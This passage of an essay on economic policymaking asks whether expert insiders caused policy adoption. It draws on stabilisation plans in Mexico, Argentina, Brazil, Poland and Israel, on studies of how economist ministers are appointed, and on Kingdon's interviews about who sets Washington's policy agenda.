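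These four cases are also all successes, so they are useful mainly for showing whether a plan's authors were already in government when the crisis broke.

The table gives the percentage rise in consumer prices from one December to the next. The Argentine figures come from *Argentina's Economic Reforms of the 1990s in Contemporary and Historical Perspective*, a history by Cavallo and his daughter, Cavallo Runde. The other figures are official statistics.

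| Plan | Last year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mexico**, Economic Solidarity Pact, December 1987 | 159 | 52 | 20 | 30 |
| **Argentina**, convertibility law, April 1991 | 1,344 | 84 | 18 | 7 |
| **Brazil**, Real Plan, new currency in July 1994 | 2,477 | 916 | 22 | 10 |
| **Poland**, Balcerowicz Plan, January 1990 | 640 | 249 | 60 | 44 |

The first-year inflation figures understate how quickly the plans worked. The figures for Argentina and Brazil include months before each plan took effect, and Poland's figure includes a single large jump in January 1990, when the government freed most prices.

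### Mexico

In August 1982 Mexico announced it could not pay its foreign debts. Miguel de la Madrid, a former budget minister, became president that December and appointed Carlos Salinas, who had a Harvard doctorate, to his old post. Aspe, who had a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had taught at a private university in Mexico City, also joined the government. He set up the national statistics institute, became Salinas's deputy in 1985, and succeeded him as budget minister in October 1987, when the ruling party made Salinas its presidential candidate.

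That autumn the stock market crashed, the peso fell and inflation accelerated. In December the government signed the Economic Solidarity Pact with unions, farmers and employers. Officials in the budget and finance ministries and the central bank had drawn up the pact, mostly within the previous few months. The government cut its spending and import tariffs, and after a round of increases the signatories agreed to hold down wages and prices while the government held the exchange rate. Aspe became finance minister when Salinas took office in December 1988. He kept renewing the pact, negotiated a reduction in the foreign debt and sold the banks the government had nationalised in 1982.

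Mexico fits the claim that ideas need insiders better than the other three countries, because the economists who wrote the plan held the relevant posts when inflation accelerated in 1987. But economists had also held those posts for the previous five years and had begun opening the country to trade. Inflation still rose from 99 per cent in 1982 to 159 per cent in 1987, partly because the price of oil collapsed in 1986.

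It is also hard to separate the experts from the leaders who chose them. Every Mexican president from 1976 to 2000 had previously run the finance or budget ministry. Presidents then in effect picked their own successors, usually from the cabinet, and when money was short, running the ministry that distributed it improved a minister's chances. Montecinos (1993), in *Economic Policy Elites and Democratic Consolidation*, describes a growing pool of "political technocrats" with foreign degrees and well-placed personal networks inside the state. The ministries that had traditionally mobilised the party's supporters lost influence, and older politicians complained that politicians like them were disappearing. By 1988 Aspe had little persuading to do, because Salinas knew economics, had been his superior in the budget ministry and largely agreed with him.

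### Argentina

Cavallo prepared for more than a decade to run Argentina's economy, but then served in the cabinet for eighteen months while others managed it.

In 1977 a group of manufacturers in the city of Córdoba founded the Fundación Mediterránea to campaign for market reforms that would favour the provinces over Buenos Aires. Cavallo, who had a doctorate from Harvard, led its research institute. Martínez and Zícari (2023), in *Domingo Cavallo y sus cambiantes estrategias políticas (1965–2001)*, describe how the foundation cultivated both main parties after democracy returned in 1983. It supplied staff to Eduardo Angeloz, the Radical governor of Córdoba, while Cavallo worked with the Peronists. When Angeloz ran against the Peronist Carlos Menem for president in 1989, the foundation had people close to both candidates. Cavallo later recalled that one of its backers, Piero Astori, was obsessed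 with identifying future leaders, and had bet on him as an economist and on Menem and Fernando de la Rúa as politicians. Menem and de la Rúa each became president and appointed Cavallo economy minister.

Cavallo also tried to persuade people by publishing. He explained his 1984 book *Volver a crecer* ("Growing Again") in person to President Raúl Alfonsín, who considered him for economy minister the following year but chose someone else. Cavallo entered Congress in 1987 as an independent on the Peronist ticket. According to Martínez and Zícari, he was often absent and introduced only one bill, to create a court in his home town.

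Menem won the 1989 election and made Cavallo foreign minister. Carrino's *Una lectura austriaca de la ley de convertibilidad en la Argentina* (2014) says that Cavallo, while in that post, offered the convertibility proposal to the economy minister, Erman González, who did not accept it. Inflation rose again, and at the end of January 1991 Menem replaced González with Cavallo. Congress passed the convertibility law less than two months later.

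The law fixed the dollar at 10,000 australes, which became one new peso in 1992, and required the central bank to hold enough foreign reserves to cover the money it had issued. The bank could therefore no longer print money to pay for the government's deficit. The law also legalized contracts in dollars, which many people were already making. Canavese's *Convertibilidad en Argentina* describes the result as a currency board, an institution that issues money only against foreign reserves. Cavallo dislikes the term. He says the fixed rate was meant to be temporary and the law would have allowed the peso to rise against the dollar.

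It isn't clear how much of the plan was ready before Cavallo took over. In El Cronista's *Cavallo reveló detalles de su plan de convertibilidad*, he says the ideas dated from the first hyperinflation in 1989 but he settled the final form in early 1991. In PBS's *Domingo Cavallo* (2002), he says he prepared the programme in two months. Some of it depended on circumstances nobody could have planned. In his first weeks as minister he let the currency float, and it settled at about 10,000 to the dollar. At that rate the central bank's reserves happened to cover nearly all the money in circulation, so he concluded he could begin.

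Menem's role is also hard to judge. He had campaigned as a traditional Peronist and promised large wage rises, but the economists around him since 1988 already agreed on selling state companies and cutting spending, and disagreed mainly about how fast to do it. Cavallo says he and Menem talked at length about economic policy when they travelled together on foreign business. By early 1991 Menem had lost three economy ministers, and his approval rating had fallen to 15 per cent.

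Cavallo's cabinet post gave him access to the president, but the proposal was not adopted while González was economy minister. Once Cavallo became economy minister himself, he brought in nearly everyone who had worked with him at the foundation. They took posts in the tax agency, the customs service, the central bank and the labour and energy departments. Cavallo writes that the government's first eighteen months had convinced Menem that giving such jobs to people who had never worked together was "a recipe for failure".

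### Brazil

In 1984 Persio Arida and André Lara Resende, two young economists at the Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, proposed a way to stop inflation without a recession or a price freeze. They thought much of Brazil's inflation continued only because everyone expected it to. Wages and contract payments rose automatically with past prices, which pushed prices up again. Arida and Lara Resende suggested introducing a second currency that kept its value and letting people switch to it voluntarily.

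The idea led to government posts for Arida and Lara Resende soon after the military gave up power in 1985. Arida joined the planning ministry and Lara Resende became a director of the central bank. They helped to prepare the Cruzado Plan, which the government launched in February 1986, but the government chose the price freeze recommended by their colleague Francisco Lopes over their own idea. Monthly inflation dropped from about 15 per cent to almost nothing, and the plan was very popular. But wages had gone up when prices were frozen, and shops began to run out of goods. The government refused to relax the freeze until after the elections of November 1986, which its party won easily. By early 1987 inflation was back above its old rate, and Arida and Lara Resende were leaving the government.

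The Cruzado Plan is a case of insiders failing to get their own proposal adopted. The economists who drew it up had good posts and a willing president, but the government used their diagnosis and not their remedy. Four more stabilisation plans failed between 1987 and 1991.

In May 1993 President Itamar Franco moved Cardoso from the foreign ministry to the finance ministry. Cardoso, who was not an economist, was Franco's fourth finance minister in eight months. He recruited a team largely from the same university department. Edmar Bacha and Gustavo Franco (no relation to the president) joined first. Later that year Arida joined to run the state development bank and Lara Resende to negotiate the foreign debt. The team persuaded Congress to give the government more control over its budget. On 1 March 1994 the government introduced the *unidade real de valor* (URV), or unit of real value.

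The URV was a unit of account. People could state prices in it but still had to pay in the old currency, at a rate the central bank announced every day. Suppose prices in the old currency rise by 50 per cent a month. On 1 March a loaf costs 100 and one URV is also worth 100. A month later both are at 150, and on 1 May both are at 225. The price of the loaf has more than doubled in the old currency but is still one URV. As more people state their prices, rents and wages in URVs, they get used to seeing them stay the same. The government then replaces the old currency with a new one worth one URV, so the loaf costs one unit of the new money and the inflation ends.

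A price freeze on 1 May would have worked much worse. A baker who had raised his price that morning would have been stuck at 225, and one who had last raised it on 1 April would have been stuck at 150 and facing ruin. The URV gave both time to adjust. The actual URV was worth 647.50 cruzeiros reais on 1 March and 2,750 on 30 June. The next day it became the real, which is still Brazil's currency. Monthly inflation fell from 47 per cent in June to under 2 per cent in August, and in October Cardoso won the presidential election.

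The government adopted the plan ten years after its authors first proposed it, and after they had spent several years outside government. That counts against the strict form of the insider claim. Their earlier posts probably still helped, because they had seen a price freeze fail firsthand and were determined not to repeat it. Franco seems to have wanted someone he trusted to stop inflation by almost any means, so he chose the minister, who then chose the economists. Their idea reached the government only after those appointments.

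Lara Resende had also changed his mind by 1992, when he proposed a currency board similar to Argentina's. If Cardoso had hired him alone that year, Brazil might have adopted that plan instead.

### Poland

Balcerowicz formed a study group of about ten young economists at Warsaw's school of planning and statistics in 1978. In 1980 the group produced a proposal to dismantle central planning, which led Solidarity, the independent trade union, to make him an adviser. The proposal assumed that communist rule would continue, so it relied on giving companies and their workers more independence instead of selling the companies. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, but members of the group kept meeting through the 1980s and studied private ownership, inflation and reforms in other countries.

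Solidarity won almost every seat it was allowed to contest in the elections of June 1989, and in August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the Soviet bloc's first non-communist prime minister. Prices were rising by tens of per cent a month. Mazowiecki wanted a finance minister who could do for Poland what Ludwig Erhard had done for West Germany after the war, but several better-known economists turned the job down. Waldemar Kuczyński, one of Mazowiecki's advisers, then approached Balcerowicz, who was about to leave for a teaching post in Britain. Balcerowicz took office in September, on condition that he could choose his own team, and brought in several people from his seminars.

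They wrote the package that autumn. Parliament passed about ten laws in the last days of December, and they took effect on 1 January 1990. The government freed most prices, cut subsidies, opened the country to foreign trade and fixed the zloty at 9,500 to the dollar. It also put a heavy tax on companies that raised wages too fast. None of this was in the proposal of 1980, so the government did not adopt a finished plan from before the crisis. The study group mainly contributed people who had argued about reform for a decade and could write laws together in three months.

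The American economist Jeffrey Sachs often gets credit for the plan. In the summer of 1989, before Balcerowicz had a government post, Sachs and his colleague David Lipton wrote an outline of a rapid move to a market economy for Solidarity's leaders, and Sachs presented it to the movement's members of parliament. He had advised Bolivia on ending hyperinflation in 1985, which gave him more authority than most Polish economists had. He and Lipton later helped win support in Washington for a loan from the International Monetary Fund and a billion-dollar fund to defend the zloty. But Balcerowicz had favoured rapid change before he worked with Sachs, and he and his deputies had to settle the details. Sachs probably did more to convince politicians that a quick transition was possible than to decide what the plan would contain.

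Poland is a second exception to the strict form of the claim. As in Chile, new rulers without an economic programme turned to a team that had been working together at a university. Poland fits the contact form only loosely, because Kuczyński entered government with Mazowiecki and nobody in the outgoing communist government put Balcerowicz forward.

### How much depended on the individuals

A supporter of the circulation argument could say it hardly mattered which economists these governments hired. Montecinos, in *Los economistas y las élites políticas en América Latina*, argues that after the debt crisis of the 1980s, Latin American economists on both the left and the right came to agree on freer trade, balanced budgets and a smaller role for the state. A president who chose almost any well-known economist in 1990 would have received broadly similar advice.

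Many of the people involved also knew one another. Cavallo lists Aspe, Bacha, Sachs and Michael Bruno among the people he met at Harvard. Bruno led the team behind Israel's 1985 plan. When Cavallo explained his programme to Menem, he used Chile as the model for opening the economy, Bolivia for ending hyperinflation and Mexico for reducing the foreign debt. Ideas travelled between governments, though often through people who held posts in them or advised them.

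The four stabilisation plans still differed considerably. Mexico relied on an agreement with unions, Argentina on a law tying the currency to the dollar, Brazil on a temporary unit of account, and Poland on freeing prices while taxing wage increases. Local conditions explain much of the difference. Mexico's ruling party controlled the main unions, Argentines already saved in dollars, and Brazilians were used to indexed contracts. But these conditions did not fully determine the plans. González faced much the same conditions as Cavallo and had rejected convertibility, and Brazil had tried five other plans before the Real Plan. The choice of minister therefore seems to have affected the method and timing of stabilisation more than the general direction of reform.

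### Plans that failed later

Argentina's convertibility law lasted less than eleven years. Prices stopped rising and the economy grew quickly for much of the 1990s, but the fixed rate made Argentine exports expensive when Brazil devalued its currency in 1999. De la Rúa brought Cavallo back as economy minister in March 2001, during a long recession. In December Cavallo limited how much people could withdraw from their bank accounts, riots followed, and he and De la Rúa resigned. The government then defaulted on its debts and abandoned the one-to-one rate. Output fell by about 11 per cent in 2002.

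Mexico's plan had also run into trouble. In December 1994, three weeks after Aspe left office, his successor devalued the peso, which lost about half its value within months. Inflation rose again, to 52 per cent in 1995. Aspe's defenders blame his successor's handling of the devaluation, while critics say Aspe had kept the peso too high for too long.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Populism Has Killed Latin America's Once-Powerful 'Technopols'* blames both crises partly on a lack of checks on overconfident finance ministers. DerGhoukassian (2002), in *Technofailure in Argentina*, accepts that the idea of technopols helps explain how the reforms came about but says it does little to explain why Argentina collapsed.

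Cavallo mostly blames overspending by the provinces and the borrowing that paid for it. He told PBS that after the Russian crisis of 1998 he would have tied the peso to a mixture of the dollar and the euro. This would have helped, since the euro fell sharply in the next two years, but he says it with hindsight. He was out of government from 1996 to 2001, so he isn't responsible for every decision to keep the fixed rate. The fixed rate was also popular with voters. De la Rúa won the 1999 election with the slogan "With me, one peso, one dollar", and even his main opponent, who said the economic model was exhausted, did not propose to abandon convertibility.

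These failures don't change the explanation of how the plans were adopted, but they show that access to ministers does not guarantee a sound plan. The Cruzado Plan and the Real Plan shared two of their main designers, yet the Cruzado Plan lasted about a year and the Real Plan succeeded. An organisation that gets its people into a finance ministry makes their ideas more likely to be adopted, whether or not those ideas are right.

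In Argentina the mistake was also unusually hard to correct. Cavallo had fixed the exchange rate by law so that later governments could not easily change it, which was a large part of why people trusted the peso in 1991. Because of that trust, households and companies had borrowed heavily in dollars by 2001, and a devaluation would ruin many of them.

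## Do expert ministers cause adoption or follow it?

In Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and Poland, a former academic took charge of a ministry and a new plan followed, usually within months. The order of events would have been the same if the president or prime minister had already wanted such a plan and picked a minister to carry it out.

Suppose twenty countries elect new presidents. Ten of the presidents want to lift controls on moving money across their borders, and each appoints a finance minister trained in free-market economics. Eight of those ten governments lift the controls. The other ten presidents do not want to lift controls and appoint party loyalists, and one of their governments lifts them. A researcher comparing the ministers will find that governments with economists lifted controls eight times as often, even if no economist changed a president's mind. This problem, in which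 wanting a policy leads to the appointment, is called reverse causation.

The figures would look the same if the economists were entirely responsible for adoption. To tell whether they were, a researcher needs to know what each president would have done with a different minister. Some theories predict that policy would have been the same. In the standard model of elections, which *I was in the world of business for 25 years* summarises, candidates adopt whatever the median voter wants, so policy does not depend on the traits of the person in office.

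### Correcting for the appointment

Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, studied 29 emerging markets from 1977 to 1999 and recorded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers. He classed finance ministers and central bankers as neoliberal, meaning broadly in favour of free markets, according to where they had studied economics. Governments with neoliberal economists in these posts were more likely to lift controls on capital, and he argues that this effect depended on having a coherent team of them.

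Chwieroth dealt with reverse causation by modelling the appointments as well as the policy. The first step estimates how likely each government was to appoint a neoliberal economist, given its economic conditions, its politics and its need to reassure investors. The second estimates the economist's effect on policy, with an added term to account for the possibility that factors missing from the first step influenced both the appointment and the policy.

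The correction is most reliable when the researcher can find a factor that affects who gets the job but doesn't directly affect the policy, but such factors are rare. For example, a fashion for appointing economists in neighbouring countries may influence who gets the job, but policies also spread between neighbours. Chwieroth's result is therefore better evidence than a simple comparison of ministers, though it still depends on how well he modelled the presidents' motives.

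Having economists in government who favor a policy may also not be enough to keep it in place. In *Sustaining open capital accounts*, Leiteritz compares Peru and Colombia. Both had an elite of free-market economists and pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and both opened their capital accounts in the early 1990s. Colombia soon brought back some controls while Peru stayed open, and Leiteritz attributes the difference to relations between business and the state.

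### Hyperinflation and budgets in Latin America

A past crisis can produce both the minister and the policy. Data on 225 economic ministers in sixteen Latin American countries, from 1961 to 2011, show that a history of hyperinflation made a government 36 to 47 per cent more likely to appoint economists with mainstream training. A two-step model similar to Chwieroth's then separates the effects on the budget:

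budget balance = *a* × (mainstream minister) + *b* × (past hyperinflation) + *c* × λ + other factors

The balance excludes interest payments, λ is the correction from the first step, and the other factors include global growth and the previous year's balance. The estimate of *a* is about 1 per cent of national income, and that of *b* is 2 to 3 per cent. Mainstream ministers ran somewhat tighter budgets than other ministers, but past hyperinflation made a larger difference, whoever the minister was.

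Alan García's first term as president of Peru ended in 1990 with prices rising by thousands of per cent a year. When he returned to office in 2006, he kept spending under control and appointed Luis Carranza, a former banker and one of the country's most orthodox economists, as finance minister. García had probably changed his mind about economic policy before he hired Carranza. His left-wing successor, Ollanta Humala, kept several of García's economic advisers to show that he too would hold inflation down.

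However, the model may underestimate ministers' effect. It counts a country as having hyperinflation in its past only once inflation has returned to normal, and in Argentina and Brazil economists in office had brought it down. Part of the effect the model attributes to the memory of hyperinflation may therefore be due to earlier ministers.

### When leaders appoint economists

In *When Do You Get Economists as Policy-Makers?*, Hallerberg and Wehner (2017) collected data on the education and careers of about 1,200 leaders, finance ministers and central bank governors in 40 developed democracies between 1973 and 2010. They estimated the probability that an economist would be appointed to one of these posts, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes from decade to decade.

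A leader from a far-left party was about 19 percentage points more likely than one from a far-right party to choose a finance minister with a doctorate in economics, and 28 points less likely to choose someone from the finance industry. Hallerberg and Wehner's explanation is that investors distrust the left, and an economist reassures them. Studies that compare economists with other ministers may therefore be comparing governments that worried about investors with governments that did not.

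Financial crises made leaders about 10 percentage points less likely to appoint finance ministers from the finance industry, but no more likely to appoint economists. The evidence on central banks is less settled. *Policymakers' economics backgrounds vary substantially across EU and OECD countries* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2013) reported that leaders were 22 per cent more likely to appoint a governor with an economics doctorate during a banking crisis. The final version finds a similar effect with one well-known list of banking crises, but not with its main list.

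Hallerberg and Wehner criticize research on what policymakers achieve for usually ignoring how those policymakers got their jobs, though they name Chwieroth as one of the few who have studied the selection of finance ministers. Their own study shows that leaders choose economists for political reasons, but it doesn't measure what the economists did once appointed.

The link between crises and expert ministers looks stronger when unelected experts are counted separately from elected ones. Alexiadou and Gunaydin's *Commitment or Expertise?* (2018) examines finance ministers in 13 West European democracies from 1980 to 2014. It defines a technocrat as someone with a background in economics, finance or academia who had never held elected office. After the 2008 financial crisis, the odds of having a technocrat as finance minister were at least six times as high as in stable periods, although the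 estimate is very imprecise. The odds of having an expert of any kind, elected or not, did not clearly change.

Alexiadou and Gunaydin argue that prime ministers wanted someone who would carry out unpopular reforms without worrying about re-election. If prime ministers had only needed someone who understood economics, they could have chosen an elected politician with the right background. George Papaconstantinou, Greece's finance minister early in its debt crisis, wrote that the crisis was "clearly erasing political careers".

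Their best evidence comes from differences between electoral systems. In some countries voters choose between candidates of the same party, so a politician's career depends on personal popularity. Prime ministers in those countries tended to turn to technocrats after 2008. Where parties decide the order of candidates on their lists, prime ministers were more likely to turn to experienced politicians. A shortage of expertise would not explain this pattern, because the electoral system doesn't make a country's politicians know less economics.

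On this account, the prime minister decides on reform before choosing the minister. Alexiadou and Gunaydin infer this from the pattern of appointments; they did not observe what prime ministers wanted. In countries such as Greece, foreign lenders also set many of the terms. Even if the inference is right, the minister still matters, because a prime minister who passes over an experienced colleague for an outsider presumably expects that the colleague would do less of what was agreed.

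Leaders also decide which ministers stay in office. *Governing for Growth?* (2026) argues that democratic leaders have reason to keep finance ministers who perform well. Long-serving ministers may therefore appear to be good for the economy partly because leaders dismissed ministers when the economy did badly.

### Israel's two plans

Israel's government disowned finance minister Yoram Aridor's anti-inflation plan in October 1983 but adopted Michael Bruno's similar plan in July 1985. Mandelkern and Shalev call this a natural experiment, and their account draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

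Both teams blamed inflation mainly on repeated devaluations. The government would devalue the currency to help exporters, which made imports more expensive. Wages were tied to prices, so they rose too. Exporters then lost their advantage, and the government devalued again. Each plan proposed one last devaluation followed by a fixed exchange rate against the dollar.

| | 1983 plan | 1985 plan |
|---|---|---|
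| **Currency** | Possibly replace the shekel with the dollar | Keep the shekel |
| **Budget cut** | $0.5 billion, when the deficit was 6.2% of GDP | $1.5 billion, when the deficit was 14.4% of GDP |
| **American aid** | Guarantee of up to $1.5 billion | Grant of $1.5 billion over two years |
| **Longer-term reforms** | None | Planned, especially of the capital market |
| **Government** | Likud-led coalition with a bare majority | Labour and Likud together |
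| **Relations with the union federation** | Open conflict | Private bargaining through the Labour Party |
| **Leading designer** | The finance minister's chief adviser | A professor |

The structure of the state hardly changed in those twenty months. Inflation got worse, rising from roughly 5–10 per cent a month in 1981–83 to 10–20 per cent in 1984–85, but the balance of payments was improving by the time the second plan appeared. Mandelkern and Shalev point out that ministers in late 1983 already thought the situation desperate and could not know that inflation would go higher.

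Party politics changed much more. When the first plan leaked, Yitzhak Shamir had been prime minister for only a few days, and a stock market crash had just wiped out many families' savings. Shimon Peres, the Labour opposition leader, said the country had never been in the hands of "such an incompetent group with such dangerous ideas". By July 1985 Peres was prime minister, and his government adopted a plan with the same central remedy.

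The Histadrut, the union federation, also had better reasons to cooperate in 1985 than under Aridor, who had tried to bypass its leaders. It called a one-day general strike against the plan, but Labour leaders had privately agreed to use their place in government to get more state money for the federation's struggling companies and health service.

The first plan was also much easier to attack. The shekel, named after an ancient Hebrew coin, was only three years old, and the press presented the plan as a proposal to give it up for the American dollar. Aridor's team might have dropped that part before announcing the plan, but the plan leaked before they could decide.

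### Why Mandelkern and Shalev stress persuasion

Mandelkern and Shalev accept that politics helps explain when a government is ready for drastic measures, but they doubt that it explains which measures the government picks. In 1985 some professors in Tel Aviv wanted large budget cuts without a fixed exchange rate, while two former central bank governors opposed radical change and favoured voluntary agreements on wages and prices. A government that only wanted to act could have chosen either approach.

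They think Bruno's team won because other people found it more convincing. They borrow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that academic standing and personal contacts are kinds of capital that an expert can convert into political influence. They rate Aridor's adviser, Yakir Plessner, low on both and Bruno high on both. Winning over the profession also helped win over the cabinet.

The second team was also more united. It formed less than a month before the government approved the plan, but most of its members had already worked together in two earlier groups, one for the Labour Party and one with American economists. The team kept its work secret even from the governor of the central bank, although the bank's head of research was a member. The 1983 team was a looser group of officials and consultants, some of whom disliked the central idea. Mandelkern and Shalev blame the leak mainly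 on this lack of unity.

Their argument has some weaknesses. They rated the teams after learning which plan had succeeded. The 1983 cabinet never considered a finished plan, so nobody knows how persuasive Aridor and Plessner would have been with two more months. The second team may also have learned from the first one's mistakes. Within weeks of the leak, Bruno circulated a proposal for a new currency tied to the dollar but with a Hebrew name, the *sela*. Mandelkern and Shalev found no sign that the first plan inspired the second, but they admit that economists had reason to distance themselves from an embarrassing failure.

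Reverse causation may affect this comparison too. An economist risks less by supporting a plan that a broad coalition is likely to pass. The professors who worked with Plessner abandoned him after the cabinet disowned the plan, when there was little to gain by staying. Better political prospects may therefore have produced some of the unity that Mandelkern and Shalev credit for the success in 1985.

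### How much the post itself adds

Both Israeli teams included senior officials, so the case can't be used to compare insiders with outsiders. Neither Aridor's post nor Bruno's reputation had been enough on its own to get a plan adopted. Stanley Fischer, one of the American economists in the joint group, later recalled that the United States had almost certainly wanted non-government economists included because Israel had professional economists who "knew what needed to be done" but were not influencing their government. They gained influence once they had an official role, which the United States had helped to create.

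Better evidence would come from ministers who left office for reasons unrelated to policy, such as sudden illness. Economists have used the unexpected deaths of presidents and prime ministers this way to test whether leaders affect economic growth. The method would work less well for finance ministers, because the leader who chose the first minister also chooses the replacement and will probably look for someone with similar views.

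Having experts inside government therefore still helps cause adoption, but less than the histories of famous reformers suggest. In the Latin American data, mainstream ministers affected budgets less than past hyperinflation did. The evidence that experts set a government's aims is weak, but there is stronger evidence that they influence its choice of method. In Israel, for example, both main parties wanted to stop inflation by 1985, and the experts' main contribution was to settle how to do it.

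## Career officials and political appointees in Kingdon's interviews

Between 1976 and 1979, John Kingdon repeatedly interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, asking which problems took up their time and why. He mainly wanted to explain why a government pays attention to some subjects and neglects others, but he also recorded whom people thought important. He counted career civil servants separately from political appointees, so his results help to show which kind of insider an idea needs.

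Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with congressional staff, civil servants, appointees, lobbyists, consultants, academics and journalists. Of these, 133 were about health and 114 about transport. He also wrote 23 case studies of federal policy, including airline deregulation and charges for using inland waterways, and checked what interviewees told him against government documents, party platforms, press coverage and opinion polls.

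### Who the respondents thought was important

For each interview, Kingdon's coders graded every type of participant as very important, somewhat important, of little importance or of no importance. The percentages in his book combine the top two grades. Suppose a trucking lobbyist said that the transport secretary had forced everyone to think about deregulation and that a career economist in the department had supplied useful figures. The coders might have marked appointees as very important and civil servants as somewhat important, and the interview would then have counted equally towards the percentages for both groups.

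| Participant | Important in this share of interviews |
|---|---|
| **The administration as a whole** | 94% |
| Political appointees | 82% |
| The president | 75% |
| The president's staff | 44% |
| **Members of Congress** | 91% |
| Congressional staff | 41% |
| **Career civil servants** | 32% |
| **Interest groups** | 84% |
| **Academics, researchers and consultants** | 66% |
| **Mass media** | 26% |

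("The administration" here means the president, the president's staff and the appointees.)

Kingdon's respondents treated career civil servants as important less than half as often as political appointees, and as very important in only one of 247 interviews. They treated academics and consultants, most of whom had no official authority, as important twice as often as civil servants. Kingdon found little sign that the permanent bureaucracy supplied presidents with much of their programme, although many political scientists had assumed it did.

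A group could score high without getting its own ideas adopted. Interest groups came close to the top of the list, but Kingdon found that they spent more effort blocking other people's proposals than promoting new ones. The percentages also show only the share of interviews in which people said a participant had some influence, not how much influence it had.

### Agendas and alternatives

Kingdon explained the ranking by distinguishing who gets a problem onto the agenda from who decides which solutions the government considers. The percentages combine the two. He concluded that visible participants mostly set the agenda. These include the president, senior appointees, prominent members of Congress, the media and people involved in election campaigns. The hidden participants, mainly academics, career officials and congressional staff, have more effect on the solutions considered. Respondents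 were talking largely about why certain subjects had become prominent, so it isn't surprising that they gave more credit to appointees.

In Kingdon's account, a president can make the whole government work on medical costs but has much less control over the proposals that come back. Members of Congress are unusual because they can affect both the agenda and the proposals. Civil servants know how existing programmes work and have often dealt with the same congressional committees for decades. Kingdon thought these advantages helped them mainly to influence policy alternatives and to carry out policies already adopted.

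The hidden participants work slowly. Kingdon compared the communities of specialists in each field to a "primeval soup" in which ideas collide, combine and mostly die out. Someone makes a proposal in a paper or at a hearing, other specialists criticise it, and a revised version appears a year or two later. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, acceptable to other specialists, affordable and likely to appeal to politicians. Most proposals that seem new are rearrangements of familiar parts, as the Tonkin Gulf resolution was.

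Kingdon applied the theory to newer cases in the second edition of *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, including President Reagan's budget cuts of 1981 and President Clinton's attempt to reform health insurance in 1993, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Reagan won office on a strong conservative mood during a period of inflation and stagnation. Think tanks had spent years developing proposals, and his budget director, David Stockman, combined them into a package. Clinton also had a problem that voters cared about and a friendly political climate, but specialists had not agreed on one solution. His reform stayed high on the agenda for months but never became law.

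President Clinton wanted health care reform and had hundreds of experts working on it inside government, but they did not make up for the lack of an agreed proposal. Kingdon's theory explains the failure well, though opponents in Congress and the insurance industry might also have defeated a better-prepared plan.

### Paul Ellwood and the health maintenance organisation

One of Kingdon's health cases seems at first to show that an outsider can get an idea adopted without holding a government position. By early 1970 the Nixon administration was worried about the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans created in 1965. Democrats were proposing national health insurance, and Nixon's health officials wanted a response that would hold down costs without a large new government programme.

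Paul Ellwood, a doctor who ran a rehabilitation institute in Minneapolis, wanted the government to encourage organisations that charged each member a fixed fee in advance and then provided all the care that person needed. He called them health maintenance organisations, or HMOs. Doctors usually charged for each treatment, so they earned more when patients were ill. An HMO would instead lose money on unnecessary operations and save money by keeping its members well.

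According to Kingdon, Ellwood happened to be on a plane with an aide to a senior health official, and their conversation led to meetings in Washington. Within weeks his idea had become an administration initiative. The health department announced in late March 1970 that it would ask Congress to let Medicare patients join HMOs, and Nixon endorsed HMOs in a message to Congress the following February.

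The story counts against the strict form of the insider claim, since Ellwood held no government post. It fits the form that requires only a contact inside government, because the aide was already in post and helped the proposal reach senior officials. But Ellwood hadn't cultivated this contact, and if the seating had been different, he might have met someone else a month later. The case is also compatible with the argument that leaders choose first, because officials were looking for this sort of proposal.

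Kingdon used cases like this to argue that looking for the origin of an idea is futile, because each source leads back to an earlier one. Prepaid medical care was decades old by 1970. The Kaiser health plan in California already had about two million members, and its founders had borrowed from earlier schemes. Kingdon thought it more useful to ask why officials were receptive in 1970, when the same idea had been available to their predecessors.

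That is a fair warning, but the meeting may still have mattered. Ellwood supplied a new name, an argument about incentives that suited a Republican administration, and a version simple enough to announce. Officials could have learned about Kaiser without him, but they might have taken longer or chosen something else. It would help to know how many other people presented plans for American medicine to officials in similar meetings that year without success.

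The plane story also covers only the start of the process. Congress did not pass the Health Maintenance Organization Act until December 1973, nearly four years after the first announcement. By then legislators and their staff had rewritten the proposal, requiring federally approved HMOs to offer a broad set of benefits that many ordinary insurers did not provide. This made the new organisations expensive, and Congress had to loosen the rules in 1976. A chance contact was enough to get Ellwood's idea onto the agenda, but it gave him little control over what Congress enacted.

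### How far the interviews can be trusted

Kingdon's interviews measured officials' reputations, so the figure of 32 per cent for career officials could be too low. If they work out of sight, people in other offices may not know how much of a proposal they wrote. Political appointees, by contrast, get credit for the policies they announce, even when their department had already written them. John Ashcroft, for example, presented a Patriot Act that drew heavily on his department's old requests.

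Later research using other methods gives some of the hidden participants a larger role. For *Taking the Lead*, Hagedorn (2015) surveyed 530 current and former congressional staff and studied five offices in detail. She asked staff how often they took a new policy idea to their member and how often the member acted on it. She found that staff often set the agenda of their own office or committee, especially if they were experienced, had a good personal relationship with the member and knew many people outside the office. She objects that staff are "anything but hidden in everyday Washington", where a newspaper publishes an annual list of the fifty most influential staff.

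Hagedorn had worked in the Senate for seven years and many of her respondents were friends or former colleagues, which probably helped her get candid answers. But they were describing their own influence, which people may exaggerate. An office's agenda is also much smaller than the government's. A senator can take up an aide's idea and introduce a bill that no one else considers.

Occasionally, though, an issue on one office's agenda moves onto the national agenda. Economists had argued since the 1960s that federal regulation kept air fares too high. In 1974 Stephen Breyer, a law professor working for a Senate subcommittee, interested its chairman, Edward Kennedy, in the subject. Kennedy's hearings the next year drew wide attention, Presidents Ford and Carter both supported reform, and Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Kennedy and the two presidents were the visible participants,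 but Breyer had picked the subject as a member of staff. Kingdon's division between visible and hidden participants is therefore a tendency, and a hidden participant trusted by a powerful person can sometimes help set the agenda as well as develop alternatives.

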